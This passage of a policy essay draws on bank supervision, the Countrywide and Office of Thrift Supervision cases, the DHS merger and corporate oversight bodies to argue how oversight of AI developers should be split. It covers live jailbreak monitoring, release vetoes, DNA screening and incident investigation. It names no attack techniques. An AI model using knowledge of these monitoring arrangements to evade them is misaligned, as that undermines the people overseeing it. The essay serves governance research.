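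Monitoring a model's live traffic fits Williamson's case for a single firm well. A developer can't list next month's jailbreaks in a contract. An outside monitor would have to build tools for one company's systems and read its users' messages, which even METR can't do under its generous agreement with Anthropic. It would also have to ask the developer to act, which would take time. If an attacker gets one useful answer a minute, he gets five during a five-minute decision inside the firm and 2,880 during a two-day negotiation.

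However, Coase and Williamson mainly explain which organization can do a job most cheaply, not whether it has reason to do enough of it. A developer may be the best organization to run a defense and still do too little, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse. Williamson also doubted that a merged firm could keep the advantages of separate ones, since top managers can't credibly promise to interfere only when it helps. For example, an AI company that bought a DNA supplier could promise not to interfere with the supplier's screening, then break that promise when money was short.

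### Two supervisors who take turns

Bank supervision provides some of the best evidence on single and multiple overseers. Strict and lenient supervisors are usually hard to compare, because a bank chooses its supervisor by choosing its charter, and a risky bank may choose a lenient one. But under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months at many American banks with state charters, depending on the bank's size. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

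*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) used this rotation to compare each bank's ratings under the two kinds of examiner from 1996 to 2010. The comparison is fair because the calendar determines which examiner comes next, regardless of the bank's condition, so over many banks and years neither kind should have examined banks at systematically worse times. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the financial crisis, and its statistical checks support treating the assignment of examiners as nearly random.

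Examiners rate a bank from 1, the best score, to 5. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, so the study says less about banks already in trouble. The two kinds of examiner applied the same rules, but their decisions were very different:

| Rating change | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

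A typical bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. The gap between federal and state ratings was largest for management quality, the rating that leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks adjusted their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, so the study may understate how much stricter those examiners were.

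State leniency seems to have done harm. Banks were more likely to fail in states where the gap between the two kinds of examiner was larger. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40% higher chance of later severe distress. Agarwal and colleagues caution that these patterns don't prove cause and effect. They found more leniency where local unemployment was high and where state supervisors had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no sign that examiners were lenient toward future employers.

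Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks every year. After the switch, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Two supervisors were therefore stricter when a bank had to satisfy both at once than when each could soften the other's decisions, so the rotation results don't by themselves show that one strict supervisor works better.

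### A lender that wanted only one regulator

Large lenders before 2008 could also change supervisors permanently. In November 2006, Countrywide announced that it would move $88.9 billion in assets to a charter under the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). It publicly justified the move with an argument for unified control, saying that it wanted to work with one regulator instead of two, as the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported.

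Internally, the company gave less flattering reasons. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes a Countrywide briefing paper that described the office as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve and "a less sophisticated regulator". Countrywide's chief executive also wrote that a risky type of mortgage important to the company's profits troubled the Federal Reserve but not the office. The office, which had been promoting its advantages to lenders, approved the move on March 5, 2007.

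Switching charters seems to have helped other banks too. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks received better ratings after switching, but failed more often than other banks with the same ratings.

A second supervisor is much less useful if the first can keep it out. Washington Mutual failed despite having two supervisors. The Office of Thrift Supervision found more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008 but took no formal enforcement action, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. The FDIC was also responsible for the bank, but the office resisted its involvement.

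Divided supervision also made it harder for regulators to see the whole market. John Snow, then Treasury secretary, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when he asked regulators about poor lending, each tended to see no problem at its own institutions. Opposition from the Office of Thrift Supervision later helped delay joint guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year. A single regulator would have seen more of the market and could have issued guidance without waiting for other agencies to agree. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of Lehman Brothers, knew that the firm was exceeding its own risk limits and did not restrain it.

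Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2011 and gave its powers to two stricter agencies. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that lenders the office had supervised then recognized more of their losses, replaced more directors and improved how they judged borrowers. Their lending to small businesses rose by about 10%, with no sign of greater risk-taking, although lenders with little capital cut back. This suggests that removing a lenient overseer can improve a system without blocking much useful activity. It doesn't show that one overseer is best, because two agencies took over.

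### Merging 22 agencies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in 2003. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* gave three reasons: the merger was very large and complex, many of the agencies already had serious problems, and failure could endanger the country.

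Four years later, auditors found that the department still had no comprehensive plan for integrating its parts (UPI, 2007). By 2013, it had made enough progress for GAO to narrow its warning to management functions such as finance and information technology. But in 2015, the department's financial auditor found serious weaknesses in its computer security for the twelfth year in a row, according to GAO's *DHS Management*. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) still listed the department's information technology and financial management as high-risk, 22 years after the merger.

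These reviews mostly assess how well the department is run, not how many attacks it prevents, and nobody knows how 22 separate agencies would have done. The merger also left out the FBI and the CIA, which had held the most important clues before the attacks. A government that merges agencies to combine evidence should first check that it is including the agencies that hold that evidence. It should also expect the merger to distract them for years, which is a serious objection when AI models change every few months.

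### Separation inside a company

A company can try to keep the speed of a single organization while giving some people inside or close to it a degree of independence. Three examples differ in who appoints these people, who pays them and what they can decide:

| | Internal audit | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Usually management, with the approval of the directors' audit committee | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The board itself, though Meta helped choose the first members |
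| Who pays | The company | Terms unpublished, but trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | A separate trust that Meta funded |
| What it can bind | Nothing | The choice of a majority of Anthropic's directors | Whether Meta keeps or removes particular posts |
| A test | WorldCom's accounts, 2002 | The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2026 | Donald Trump's suspension, 2021 |

Insiders can find things that outsiders can't. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, began to suspect that the company was hiding expenses. The chief financial officer, her boss on most matters, asked her to postpone her audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, and within two weeks WorldCom had fired him and disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud, partly because WorldCom had refused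 it access to important records.

But internal auditors are useful only if somebody listens to them. TD Bank's auditors raised concerns for years with little effect. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Lehman Brothers executives left their risk officer out of the decision to buy a major stake in a property company.

Anthropic's trust has more formal power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares that initially let it elect one of five directors and later a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that it can also remove the directors it selects. Its appointees now make up a majority of the board. The trust therefore has authority over who runs the company, but it can't itself block a model's release.

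The company dropped its commitment to pause, which is the kind of decision the trust should scrutinize. Earlier versions of the policy required the directors to consult the trust about changes but gave it no veto. Outsiders can't tell what the trustees advised. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, criticize the trust for its "near-total opacity", its one-year terms and the shareholders' powers to override its decisions.

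Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they are not neutral about which design is better. By their count, the board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations, and Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. The board's best-known case began when Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely in January 2021. The board ruled that Facebook could suspend him, but not without a time limit or clear standard. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

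But the board has power only over individual cases. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that Meta had acted hastily. A company can therefore accept an outsider's rulings on particular posts while keeping control of its rules.

AI developers could still copy the way the board is funded. If a developer put money for its safety reviewers into a trust it couldn't revoke, a budget cut that weakened every other layer of defense would no longer weaken the reviewers too. The reviewers would also need sole authority over some decision, such as whether a particular safeguard had passed its tests.

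### Deciding what to unify

Who should operate a defense depends mainly on how fast the defender must act and who holds the data. If only one organization can see the evidence in time, that organization has to act. The likelihood that one cause will disable several layers of defense determines whether someone else should check the operator's work, and the harm a false alarm would do affects whether the checker should be able to block something or only report on it.

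| Defense | Time to act | Who holds the data | Risk of a common cause if one firm controls it | Cost of a false alarm | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Seconds or minutes | Developer | High | Usually small, but there are many | Developer acts, outsiders test it later |
| Release decisions | Weeks | Developer, which can share it | High | A delayed product | Developer and an outside body must both approve |
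| DNA order screening | Hours or days | DNA company | High if an AI developer owned it | Delayed research | DNA company decides, separately from AI developers |
| Incident investigation | Weeks or months | Everyone involved | Very high | A mistaken finding | One investigator outside all the defenders |

Live monitoring should stay with the developer. Suppose that one message in a million is part of an attack that would do $1 million in damage, and the developer's monitoring misses 10% of those messages. An outside reader who caught half of the missed messages would prevent an average of five cents of damage per message read, which is less than it would cost to pay a person to read each one. But outsiders could send disguised attacks through the system and examine a sample of its decisions. Their work wouldn't slow any response, and it could reveal that a budget cut had weakened the monitoring.

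The same calculation favors an outside check on releases, because releases are few and each matters much more. Suppose one release in 50 would lead to $10 billion in damage, the developer's own review misses half of these dangerous models, and an outside body would stop half of those it misses. The outside check then prevents an average of $50 million in damage per release. If a delay costs $20 million a week, the check is worth a wait of up to two and a half weeks. These figures are invented, but they suggest giving the outside body both a veto and a deadline. Developers should not be able to choose the body, or they could do what Countrywide did.

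DNA screening leaves enough time for an AI developer to warn a supplier about a serious suspect, so the two don't need a common owner. A single office that received records from every supplier would still help against buyers who split an order across suppliers, because it might see all the pieces when no single supplier does. Each supplier should still be able to refuse orders on its own, so that a mistake at the office doesn't disable screening at all of them.

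A single body should investigate incidents, but like the NTSB, it should not run any of the defenses. The relevant records are scattered among many companies, so the investigator needs the power to demand all of them. The companies must preserve their logs right away, but the investigator can take months to reach its conclusions.
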